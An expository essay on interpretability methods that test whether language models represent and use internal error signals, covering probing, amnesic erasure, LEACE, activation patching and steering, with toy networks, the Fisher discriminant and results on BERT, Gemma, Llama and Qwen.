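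*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) summarises Nicholas Shea's account of representation as requiring information that helps to explain how a system performs a task function. A task function is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The choice of task therefore affects whether a signal can represent error. If training stabilised only the continuation of text in the way people write it, "Caerleon" might be a good continuation, and there would be no error to represent. If later training rewarded Mistral for correct answers, "Caerleon" is a failure at a task the model learned. Harding notes that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, which makes it harder to say what their task functions are.

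Harding avoids this problem by letting the researcher specify the task, and proposes three criteria that an experiment can test:

- **Information:** a probe can predict the property from the hidden states on held-out examples.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a hidden state can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher removes some of that information from the hidden state and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the state, so Harding uses probes as substitutes for them. The change must make every plausible and successful probe for the property less certain, for instance by moving its prediction from 90% "wrong" to 50%, while leaving the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. No experiment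 can try every probe, and Harding treats the criteria as an ideal that real experiments approximate.

The output must also get worse in the expected way. If a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time, weakening its information about singular and plural should push it towards an even split between "is" and "are". A switch to "was" would be evidence that the change had disturbed something else. For the signal at "Caerleon", a suitable task would be answering the follow-up question "Is that right?", and weakening the signal should make Mistral worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Harding doesn't expect any effect on inputs where the property is irrelevant, so finding no effect on a task that doesn't depend on whether Mistral's answer was right would prove little.

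These criteria make representation relative to a task. A signal that Mistral used to answer "Is that right?" but not to write an essay would represent error only in the first task. *Representation in large language models (2025)* objects that this makes claims about representation much less general and therefore weaker as explanations. For error signals, the restriction is useful because researchers must say where they expect the signal to matter.

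### Standards for belief-like states

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal state to resemble a belief. They have in mind a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a degree of confidence, and helps determine what the model writes. A state can meet the requirements to a greater or lesser degree.

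Accuracy means the state is mostly right on questions where there is good reason to expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence means it treats related sentences consistently. If it marks "The town is Caerleon" as false, it should mark "The town is not Caerleon" as true, and rewording either sentence should make no difference. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to Azaria and Mitchell's data, and the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe that fails this way has probably learned something that correlates with truth in the original sentences but is not truth.

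Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state works across subjects. Error signals do poorly on this criterion, since the probes trained by Orgad and colleagues and by Cencerrado and colleagues showed limited transfer. But Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity mainly because it makes a representation useful to researchers. They allow that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence against an error representation that works within one subject.

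Their last requirement is that the model tends to use the state as a belief when producing its output. In one test they imagine, researchers ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If they push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. Such effects are harder to predict than changes in grammar, because true beliefs would help a model deceive as much as inform.

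All four requirements concern the truth of a sentence, but representing one's own error requires more. A model could mark "The town is Caerleon" as false wherever it appears, including in a user's message. To represent the sentence as its own mistake, the model would also have to connect it with the answer it had given. For instance, it might retract the claim if it had made it earlier, but correct the user if the user had made it.

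The standards call for different experiments on the signal at "Caerleon":

| Standard | What the signal must do | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Vary with whether the answer is wrong | Fit a probe and test it on new questions |
| Usable information | Vary with wrongness in a form that later layers could read | Do the same with a linear probe |
| Dretske | Affect the output because it goes with errors | Change the signal, and compare saved copies of the model from different stages of training to see how the effect arose |
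| Shea | Help to explain success at a task that training stabilised | Change the signal and measure performance on that task |
| Harding | Carry information that the model uses, and be capable of being wrong | Weaken the signal, or correct it where it is wrong, while keeping other properties fixed |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Be accurate, coherent and uniform, and tend to guide the output | Test the probe on negations, rewordings and new subjects, then reverse the signal |

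### When a probe flags a correct answer

If the probe marks the correct answer, "Blaenavon", as an error, the mistake could be the model's or only the probe's, and the score isn't enough to tell which.

Suppose a probe classifies one of Mistral's right answers as wrong. If the later layers respond to the signal as they do for right answers, Mistral continues without expressing doubt, and only the probe is wrong. If they respond as they do for wrong answers, Mistral might add "though I am not certain". The hidden state would then misrepresent the right answer as wrong, which would explain the needless doubt. If no later layer responds to the signal, the model has not misrepresented the answer, and the error is again only in the probe.

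In Harding's test, researchers change the hidden state so that the probes give the true label. If the output improves as expected, here by losing the needless doubt, the state had misrepresented the answer. But Blaenavon is a small town, so the signal might accurately measure how rare its name is, and reducing the signal might remove the doubt for that reason. Harding therefore requires the readings of probes for other properties, such as rarity, to stay the same. If researchers cannot change one property without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the state represents. Rarity and error do not always occur together, though, so researchers can run the test on answers where only one is present.

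The information view cannot account for this kind of mistake. Baker and colleagues give the example of people who see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responded identically to faces and to outlets that look like faces, it would carry perfectly accurate information about the category "face or face-like outlet". Its response to an outlet counts as a mistake only relative to a goal, such as recognising other people. Likewise, a signal that is high for both wrong answers and rare right ones is accurate about the category "wrong or rare".

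*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* describes a clear case of misrepresentation in a small network. Part of the network tracks whether two faces show the same expression, and a later part uses the result to choose a label. When the network treats two different inputs as the same, it outputs the wrong label, and the misrepresentation helps explain why.

Some accounts don't treat misrepresentation as a separate criterion. *Representation in large language models* drops it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant, since any state that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. Still, the false alarm over "Blaenavon" is a useful test because it separates what the probe reads from how the model responds.

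### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode information from brain recordings. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argued that successful decoding is not strong evidence of what the brain represents, because a decoder may rely on information that the brain does not use. Changing brain activity provides stronger evidence. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which intervening on a motion-sensitive area changed monkeys' judgements of which way dots were moving. In people, stimulating an area that responds to faces produces face-like perceptions, and damage to it impairs face recognition.

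The brain also produces an error signal called the error-related negativity, a change in voltage at the scalp that follows a mistake within about a tenth of a second. Researchers have recorded it after mistakes that people did not report noticing, although studies disagree about how much weaker it is in those cases. An observer with electrodes could therefore sometimes detect an error that the person would deny.

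On the information view, the person's brain represents that error. On a use-based view, it may or may not, because a signal can be used without the person reporting the mistake. It might affect attention or learning on the next attempt, for example. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about working memory, where one part of the brain may hold information for another without any visible effect on behaviour. So the fact that Mistral doesn't write "I was wrong" doesn't show that it doesn't use the signal. Its attention layers could carry the signal forward from "Caerleon", and the effect might appear only several sentences later.

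### Is it too strict to require use?

It seems that a state can count as a representation without guiding behaviour on every occasion. A driver may know that a bridge is closed and still head towards it out of habit, but the driver has still represented the closure.

The objection works against that extreme version, but Herrmann and Levinstein require only that a model tends to use the state. The driver meets this requirement, because the same knowledge would guide the driver's answer to "Is the bridge open?" and would probably make the driver turn if a passenger mentioned the river. The example gives no reason to think that something could count as knowledge if it never affected anything the driver said, did, remembered or felt.

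UnifiedQA may be like the driver. Its answers were fairly accurate under ordinary prompts, so under those prompts it might use the information that Burns and colleagues' probe detects, and rely on something else when the prompt is full of wrong answers. Or its answers may never depend on the direction the probe found, even under ordinary prompts. Accuracy figures can't distinguish these possibilities, but changing the signal under both kinds of prompt could.

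Researchers can test the signal at "Caerleon" by changing it in several contexts, such as asking Mistral whether its answer was right, asking how confident it is, offering "I don't know" as an option, and letting it continue writing. If the change affects Mistral's reply in a way that fits having made a mistake, the model uses the signal as a sign of error in that context, even if it usually goes on to repeat the wrong town. An effect that appears only after researchers retrain the model shows only that a model could learn to use the signal.

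No set of prompts can prove that a model never uses a signal. Sion makes a similar point about decoding, where a failure to detect something supports conclusions only about the method and cases tested. If changing the signal doesn't alter the output, the result is stronger evidence when the same kind of change, at the same strength, does alter the output for another signal that researchers already know the model uses.

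## How can one test whether a model uses a signal it carries?

Researchers can test whether changing a signal changes the output by adding a fixed amount to the signal (steering), removing it (erasure), or replacing it with its value from another run (activation patching). Two networks small enough to work through by hand show why these interventions can give different results on the same signal.

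### Two toy networks

Each network has to give the right one of two answers, +1 or −1, and its hidden state holds just two numbers. One number, a, is a first guess at the answer, and it is right 70% of the time. The other, e, is +1 when the guess is right and −1 when it is wrong. The networks differ only in what they do next:

- Network A outputs the sign of a. It always gives its first guess, so its accuracy is 70%.
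- Network B outputs the sign of a × e. It keeps right guesses and reverses wrong ones, so its accuracy is 100%.

A linear probe that looks only at e detects every wrong guess in both networks, so probing cannot tell them apart.

Suppose researchers steer network B by adding 2 to e. The signal becomes 3 for right guesses and 1 for wrong ones. Both values are positive, so B outputs every guess unchanged and its accuracy falls to 70%. If they subtract 2 instead, the values become −1 and −3, so B reverses every guess and its accuracy is 30%.

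Researchers can erase the signal by setting e to its average, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, in every example. The value no longer varies, so it carries no information about which guesses are wrong. Because 0.4 is positive, B again outputs every guess unchanged, as network A does.

In activation patching, researchers save e from a run on one example and insert it into a run on another. If they pair the examples at random, B is right whenever the two have the same value of e, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

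| Change to e | Accuracy of network A | Accuracy of network B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 100% |
| Add 2 | 70% | 70% |
| Subtract 2 | 70% | 30% |
| Set to the average, 0.4 | 70% | 70% |
| Replace with e from a random run | 70% | 58% |

Steering never improves either network, even though B depends completely on e. Steering shifts e the same way for every example, but B needs e to differ between right and wrong guesses. So if steering fails to correct a model's mistakes, the model may still be using the signal. Erasure does distinguish the networks, because it lowers B's score by 30 points and doesn't change A's.

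Steering can still show that a model uses a signal if researchers count changed outputs instead of improvements. Adding 2 changes 30% of B's outputs and none of A's. The added value must be large enough, though. Adding 0.5 gives values of 1.5 and −0.5, which have the same signs as before, so even B's outputs stay the same.

### Information that a task does not need

The case for such tests on language models came from experiments in which probes found information that could not help a network with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes on these networks still told past from present in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, against 50% for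 guessing. They did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses.

Much of this information came from the word vectors used to initialise the networks. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the probes' accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%. But a simpler experiment showed that a network can also pick up useless information during training. The task was to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the c well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. The probes did worse on networks with smaller hidden states, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

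Ravichander and colleagues recommended suppressing a property and checking whether the network can still do its task. If accuracy does not fall, the network does not need the property, but they added that a fall in accuracy does not show that the property matters.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this idea into a procedure and applied it to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. For a property with two values, it works as follows:

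1. Fit a linear probe with weights w to predict the property from the hidden state h.
2. Replace h with h − [(w·h)/(w·w)]w, which removes the part of h that the probe reads. The dot product of w with the new state is then zero for every input.
3. Fit another probe to the altered states and remove its direction too. Repeat until no new probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common value.
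4. Let the model continue from the altered state, and measure how much its output changes.

A probe predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing this information changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words only from 94.0% to 94.2%. Information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, was also easy to decode, but erasing it cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasing the property would reduce BERT's accuracy.

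The null result for phrases applies only to the task and layer that Elazar and colleagues tested. In that task, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which is why its accuracy was so high. When they hid the word, as in BERT's original training, erasing the starts of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and erasing the ends lowered it by 1.5. Removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points. So BERT seems to make some use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a missing word.

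### Erasing a signal without erasing everything else

Almost any large change to a hidden state makes a model worse, so a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model used the erased property. For comparison, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. With coarse parts of speech, BERT's accuracy was 90% after the random removal and 62% after the targeted erasure. The researchers also gave the true labels back to the model and retrained the layers that followed. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to account for the loss, although the erasure may also have removed other things.

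These controls can overturn a result. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiments with a finer set of parts of speech. The step-by-step erasure cut accuracy from 94% to 15%, but removing as many random directions cut it to 5%, so the first drop was not good evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information. The procedure had applied 765 projections to vectors of 768 numbers, which left little of the original vectors.

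*LEACE* (2023) introduces a more precise erasure method of the same name, based on a proof about averages. If the average hidden state is the same for right and wrong answers, any linear probe gives both classes the same average score. For the losses that researchers normally use to fit probes, replacing the scores in a class with their average never makes the loss worse. A probe that gives every answer the same score therefore does at least as well as any other linear probe.

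LEACE makes the class averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible:

1. It rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. It removes the directions that separate the class averages.
3. It undoes the rescaling.

For a label with two values, such as right and wrong, LEACE removes at most one direction. If the toy networks' guesses of +1 are right as often as their guesses of −1, LEACE sets e to 0.4.

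When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about finer parts of speech, BERT's accuracy fell to 71%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 94%. This is good evidence that BERT uses the information. The cruder method had damaged too much else to show this.

LEACE gives right and wrong answers the same average on every linear score, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages do not ensure an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose that after erasure every right answer scores 0, while 90 of 100 wrong answers score 1 and the other 10 score −9. Both classes average 0, but a wrong answer outscores a right one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9. Researchers who measure their probes by AUROC should measure it again after erasure.

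The guarantee also covers only linear probes. If right answers sit at 0 along some direction and wrong answers sit at +1 or −1 equally often, the averages already match and LEACE changes nothing. A later layer could still detect the errors by measuring the distance from 0. So if erasing a signal with LEACE leaves the output unchanged, the model may still be using the signal in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

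### Swapping hidden states between runs

Activation patching can test this without a probe. Researchers run the model on a source input and save its hidden states. They then run it on a target input, replacing the hidden state at one token and layer with the saved one. If the output moves towards the output for the source input, it depends on something in the replaced state.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with linear probing in a vision transformer, which divides an image into a grid and treats each cell as a token. They trained the model to count between one and ten black shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy. The model computes its answer from an extra token, CLS, which gathers information from the rest of the image.

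In one experiment, the source image contained two shapes and the target contained only one of them. Huang and Chang copied the hidden state at the shared shape from the source run to the target run. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though the target already contained that shape. Probes on such tokens recovered the count only weakly at these layers. In the final layers, the probes' accuracy rose above 90%, but copying the same token no longer changed the answer. Probes could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only near the end.

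The middle-layer result shows that a model can depend on a hidden state even when a probe does poorly on it. But patching replaces everything the token carries, so the result does not show that the model uses an exact count from that state. When the source had three shapes and the target had one, copying the shared shape raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The tokens probably carry something that helps the model count, in a form that a linear probe trained on exact totals cannot fully recover.

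The final-layer result partly follows from the model's design. Once the last layer has moved information into CLS, nothing at the other tokens can affect the answer. Language models have a similar limit. After the last layer, the hidden state at "Caerleon" helps determine the next token, but no layers remain to carry it to later positions. If a probe finds an error signal only there, that signal cannot directly cause a retraction two sentences later.

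Patching whole states is harder to interpret in studies of errors. Copying the state at "Blaenavon" into a run where Mistral output "Caerleon" would transfer the name of the town along with any error signal. Mistral might then label its answer correct only because the patch supplied the right name. Researchers can instead patch only the part of the state along a probe's direction, but this assumes that direction is the right one.

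### Does a model use what its truth probe reads?

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this assumption on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer incorrectly when asked whether each was true or false. A linear truth probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The probe detected the truth of statements in the prompt, not the model's own mistakes, but the experiment shows how far a probe's classifications can differ from a model's answers.

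They split the hidden state into features using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, here 16,384. They then ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features that the probe weighted heavily were still not among those to which the output was most sensitive.

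Next they removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's score, so a probe's reading can change considerably while the model's answers stay mostly the same.

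Features chosen partly for their influence on the output unsurprisingly had more influence. But the 16 features that ranked highest on that measure alone changed only 5% of answers, so both rankings contributed. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18% of answers, which suggests that Gemma uses part of what the probe reads.

The changes didn't make the model more truthful. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features on a set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Some of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" ones.

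Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, with 74 of the 90 changed answers going from right to wrong. If the model had been using these features to work out which answer was false, removing them should have pushed its accuracy towards 50%. Tiwari and colleagues suggest instead that the features provide evidence for answering "True", so the model leans towards "False" without them. So the model uses the signal, but perhaps not in the way the name "truth probe" implies. The main results come from one layer of one 9-billion-parameter model.

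### When the effect is in the wrong place

Erasing a signal can fail to change the output because later layers rebuild it. After erasing coarse parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, Elazar and colleagues fitted new probes to the layers above. These lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 after erasures in the second half of the network. BERT's input included the words in this experiment, so it could probably work out their parts of speech again. When the researchers hid each word and erased the information at the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common category.

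If network B could use a spare copy of e, erasing the main copy would leave its accuracy at 100%, just as in network A. *LEACE* therefore proposes erasing a property at every layer in turn, fitting each erasure to hidden states that already reflect the previous ones. Erasing parts of speech this way in LLaMA 7B raised the average number of bits needed to predict each byte of text from 0.69 to 1.73 (lower is better), while removing random directions at every layer left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so using that method alone would have made parts of speech look more important than they are.

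The effects of different features can also cancel out. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing the top 96 shared features changed 31% of answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10%, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answers the other way. Testing only the whole set would have made the features seem much less important than they were.

The opposite problem is that an intervention may have an effect only because it damages other properties that the model uses. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes measuring both how completely an intervention changes the target property and how well it preserves other properties. It combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, so an intervention that scores 0.9 on the first and 0.5 on the second gets 0.64. An intervention that does nothing gets 0, even though it preserves every other property. Improving one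 score often lowers the other, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions may remove more of the target but also cause more collateral damage.

Random directions can be too easy a control for this kind of damage. Hidden states usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction tends to carry little of that variation, so removing it changes little. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control. In models trained on both text and images, they removed the direction that separated the average text state from the average image state. Removing it from Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy by 28 points on navigation puzzles described in words but raised it by 6 points on logic expressions.

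Across the first eight layers, removing the chosen direction hurt spatial tasks by 15 points more than logic tasks. Removing other directions that made up equally large parts of the hidden state produced no such gap.

### Effects that the model never produces by itself

Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that patching along a single direction can activate a normally inactive pathway. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, u and d. The next layer adds d to the output and doesn't use u. On ordinary inputs, u varies but d is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call u disconnected and d dormant.

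Suppose u is +1 in the source run and −1 in the target run, and d is 0 in both. Copying the whole hidden state from the source run changes u to +1 and leaves d at 0, so the output stays the same. Patching only along the direction that gives u and d equal weight sets u + d to its source value, 1, and leaves u − d at its target value, −1. This makes u = 0 and d = 1. The patch changes the output by giving d a value that it never has on ordinary inputs.

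A probe along the same direction would separate the two runs perfectly, because u differs between them. The direction would then pass both the decoding and patching tests, although the network never uses the difference in u. Steering can mislead in the same way. If pushing along a direction changes the output, later layers can respond to that direction, but they may never do so when the model runs normally.

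Makelov and colleagues also found this pattern in a language model, using sentences that mention two people, where the model must predict which name comes next. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports their figures. Patching along one direction in an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%.

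Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. One reason to take this reply seriously is that the direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same place. Other information in the whole state can counteract the part under study, so a gap between the two results does not prove that a direction is illusory. The gap is still a reason to check whether ordinary inputs ever vary along the part of the direction that the next layer reads. If they don't, the patch shows how the network could respond to a signal without showing that it responds to the one it carries.

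## Why can the best direction for reading a signal be a poor one to push?

A probe's weight vector has as many entries as the model's hidden state, so researchers often use it as a steering vector. But the best weights for reading a signal depend partly on noise unrelated to the signal. Pushing the hidden state along those weights can therefore fail even if the model uses the signal.

### How noise tilts a probe

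Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, x and y. Wrong answers average 5 higher than right ones on x, and the two classes have the same average y. The mean difference is then Δμ = (5, 0). The numbers also vary within each class, and both classes have the same covariance matrix:

Σ = [[100, 9.9], [9.9, 1]]

The 100 and the 1 are the variances of x and y, so their standard deviations are 10 and 1. The 9.9 is the covariance of x and y, so their correlation is 0.99. Noise that raises x nearly always raises y by about a tenth as much.

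A probe that reads only x does poorly because a gap of 5 is small next to a standard deviation of 10, and one that reads only y does no better than chance. But y closely tracks the noise in x, so subtracting 9.9y from x removes most of the noise and keeps the whole gap. Suppose right answers average 0 on both numbers, and one right answer has x = 10 and y = 1 while one wrong answer has x = −5 and y = −1. On x alone, the right answer looks more like an error than the wrong one, but on x − 9.9y the right answer scores 0.1 and the wrong one 4.9.

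The general rule comes from asking which weights w separate the classes best. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δμ, and the variance of the score within a class is w·(Σw). The Fisher discriminant is the w that maximises the gap in units of standard deviation:

d′ = w·Δμ / √(w·(Σw))

Doubling w leaves d′ unchanged, so one can fix the gap and look for the smallest variance. Changing w by a small vector v changes the gap by v·Δμ and the variance by about 2v·(Σw). At the minimum, any v that leaves the gap alone must also leave the variance alone, to a first approximation. So Σw is perpendicular to everything that is perpendicular to Δμ, which means that Σw points along Δμ. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives the direction of the discriminant:

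w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

In the example, the discriminant is (1, −9.9), the same weights as before. Its d′ is 5/√1.99, or about 3.54, while the d′ along Δμ, which uses x alone, is 5/10 = 0.5. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The AUROC is then about 0.99 for the discriminant and about 0.64 along Δμ.

The two directions are about 84 degrees apart, entirely because of the noise. If x and y had equal variances and no correlation, the discriminant would point along Δμ.

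### What a push along the tilt does

Pushing the state along each direction has very different effects:

| Push | Change in x | Change in y | Change in x − 9.9y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along Δμ, length 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Along the discriminant, length 5 | 0.5 | −5 | 50 |
| Along the discriminant, length 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 5 |

Adding Δμ moves the average right answer to the average wrong one. A push of the same length along the discriminant changes x by only a tenth as much. It also moves y by five standard deviations, to a place where neither class has examples.

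The push of length 0.5 changes the probe's score as much as adding Δμ does, but moves x only 1% of the distance between the classes. It does this by lowering y, which measures the noise, so the probe subtracts too little from x and classifies a right answer as wrong.

Whether the model's output changes depends on what the next layer reads. If that layer reads only x, a push along the discriminant has a tenth of the effect of an equally long push along Δμ. If it computes x − 9.9y, the push along the discriminant has ten times the effect. Adding Δμ is safer in one respect, because it changes any weighted sum of x and y by exactly the average difference in that sum between right and wrong answers.

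A layer that computes x − 9.9y uses the error signal as well as any linear layer could, yet its weight vector is 84 degrees from Δμ. So a near-right angle between a probe and a mean difference doesn't by itself show that a model doesn't use the signal, and this also holds for the angle measured for made-up names. In high dimensions, 84 degrees is not especially close to a right angle, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are usually within 2 degrees of perpendicular.

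### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when interpreting classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the recordings, from a pattern, how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For example, one channel might pick up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The pattern is 1 and 0, because the second channel contains none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used the filter's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

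To convert a filter into a pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply it by the covariance matrix of the data. Using Σ from the two-number example gives

Σw = (100 − 9.9 × 9.9, 9.9 − 9.9 × 1) = (1.99, 0),

which points along Δμ. (Their formula uses the covariance of all the data, including the difference between the classes, but this gives the same direction.) *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that, for the Fisher discriminant, the conversion completely removes the influence of variables like y, which help only by cancelling noise.

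Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each. Three kinds of filter had average correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern. After conversion, the correlations were at least 0.96. The filters varied much more between datasets than the converted patterns did, because the filters depended on the noise in each dataset.

A pattern still doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the signal. Haufe and colleagues note that when experimenters control brain activity and measure behaviour, they need a model of how the behaviour depends on the activity. Steering a language model is this kind of experiment. Δμ also contains any other difference between the classes, such as the rarity of names, so pushing along it may affect the output through one of those differences rather than through the error signal.

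### Comparing reading and pushing in language models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, with one main layer per model, a little before the middle of the network.

Their first concept was truthfulness. The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with lists of true and false answers. The second was sentiment, for which they used 2,000 positive and negative reviews from Yelp. They calculated each direction as

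w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

scaled to length 1. I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to the variance of every number in the hidden state. When λ is very large, the added variance swamps Σ and w points along Δμ. As λ shrinks, w tilts to cancel noise. In the two-number example, the angle from Δμ is 6 degrees at λ = 100, 42 degrees at λ = 10 and 79 degrees at λ = 1.

With real hidden states, λ is also necessary because each state contains thousands of numbers and the researchers had fewer examples than that, so their estimate of Σ had no inverse. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per number, because the scale of hidden states differs enormously between models.

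A larger push usually has a larger effect, so a fair comparison needs a common limit. Sadeghi and Becker measured each push's side effect, which is the average change it made to the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, and compared all directions at the same side effect. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones after "Overall, the experience was".

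In all six combinations of model and concept, probes worked best at λ = τ or 3τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC along Δμ was only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to Δμ, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. In the clearest case, Gemma, Δμ had an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, much like Δμ in the two-number example, but pushing along it still changed the output.

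For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ. For sentiment, the best probe was about as effective as Δμ (99% to 111% of its effect), and directions between the probe and Δμ had 27% to 56% more effect than Δμ.

The difference between truthfulness and sentiment did not hold up well. In the main experiment, the probe and the steering test used different texts. The sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review, for instance, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, the results changed considerably:

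| Concept | Model | Best probe AUROC, original texts | Steering effect at λ = τ relative to Δμ, original texts | The same, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.96 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.96 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.97 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.98 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.97 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.98 | 100% | 54% |

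The sentiment figures for Llama and Qwen are lower here than for their best probes, which were at λ = 3τ. With matched texts, the direction at λ = τ steered sentiment only weakly in every model. Gemma's 130% for truthfulness is due more to a weaker Δμ than to a stronger probe, since removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of Δμ by about two thirds.

The order of the two optima was much more stable. With matched texts, the best direction for steering was still closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing in all six combinations. The researchers also repeated the original comparison at ten depths in each model, and the order held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the ranges of near-best directions overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where pushing along Δμ did not make the true answer more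 likely. All 60 combinations come from the same three models and two datasets, so they are not independent confirmations.

### Why the probes steered weakly

Sadeghi and Becker checked a simple explanation, that the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ. At the probe end of the range, the cosine of the angle with Δμ was 0.25 to 0.46, so only that fraction of a push's length lay along Δμ. The limit on side effects allowed pushes there to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as pushes along Δμ, which was not enough to make up for the angle.

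For truthfulness in Qwen, this explanation predicts that the direction at λ = τ has 33% of the effect of Δμ, and the measured figure was 25%. At 10τ, it predicts 79%, and the measured figure was 80%. But for Gemma at λ = τ, it predicts 33%, and the measured figure was 64%. It also underestimates the effect for sentiment, so other parts of the push must have some effect. Still, the explanation correctly predicts roughly where steering works best in all six combinations.

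A signal can remain easy to read at a layer where pushing along the mean difference (Δμ) has little effect. At layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.96, and pushing along Δμ raised the log-probability of the true answer, relative to the false one, by 0.33. At layer 28, the AUROC was still 0.94, but the effect of the push was only 0.01, even though the researchers allowed a larger side effect there. Having fewer layers left can't be the whole reason, because pushing on sentiment worked at both layers.

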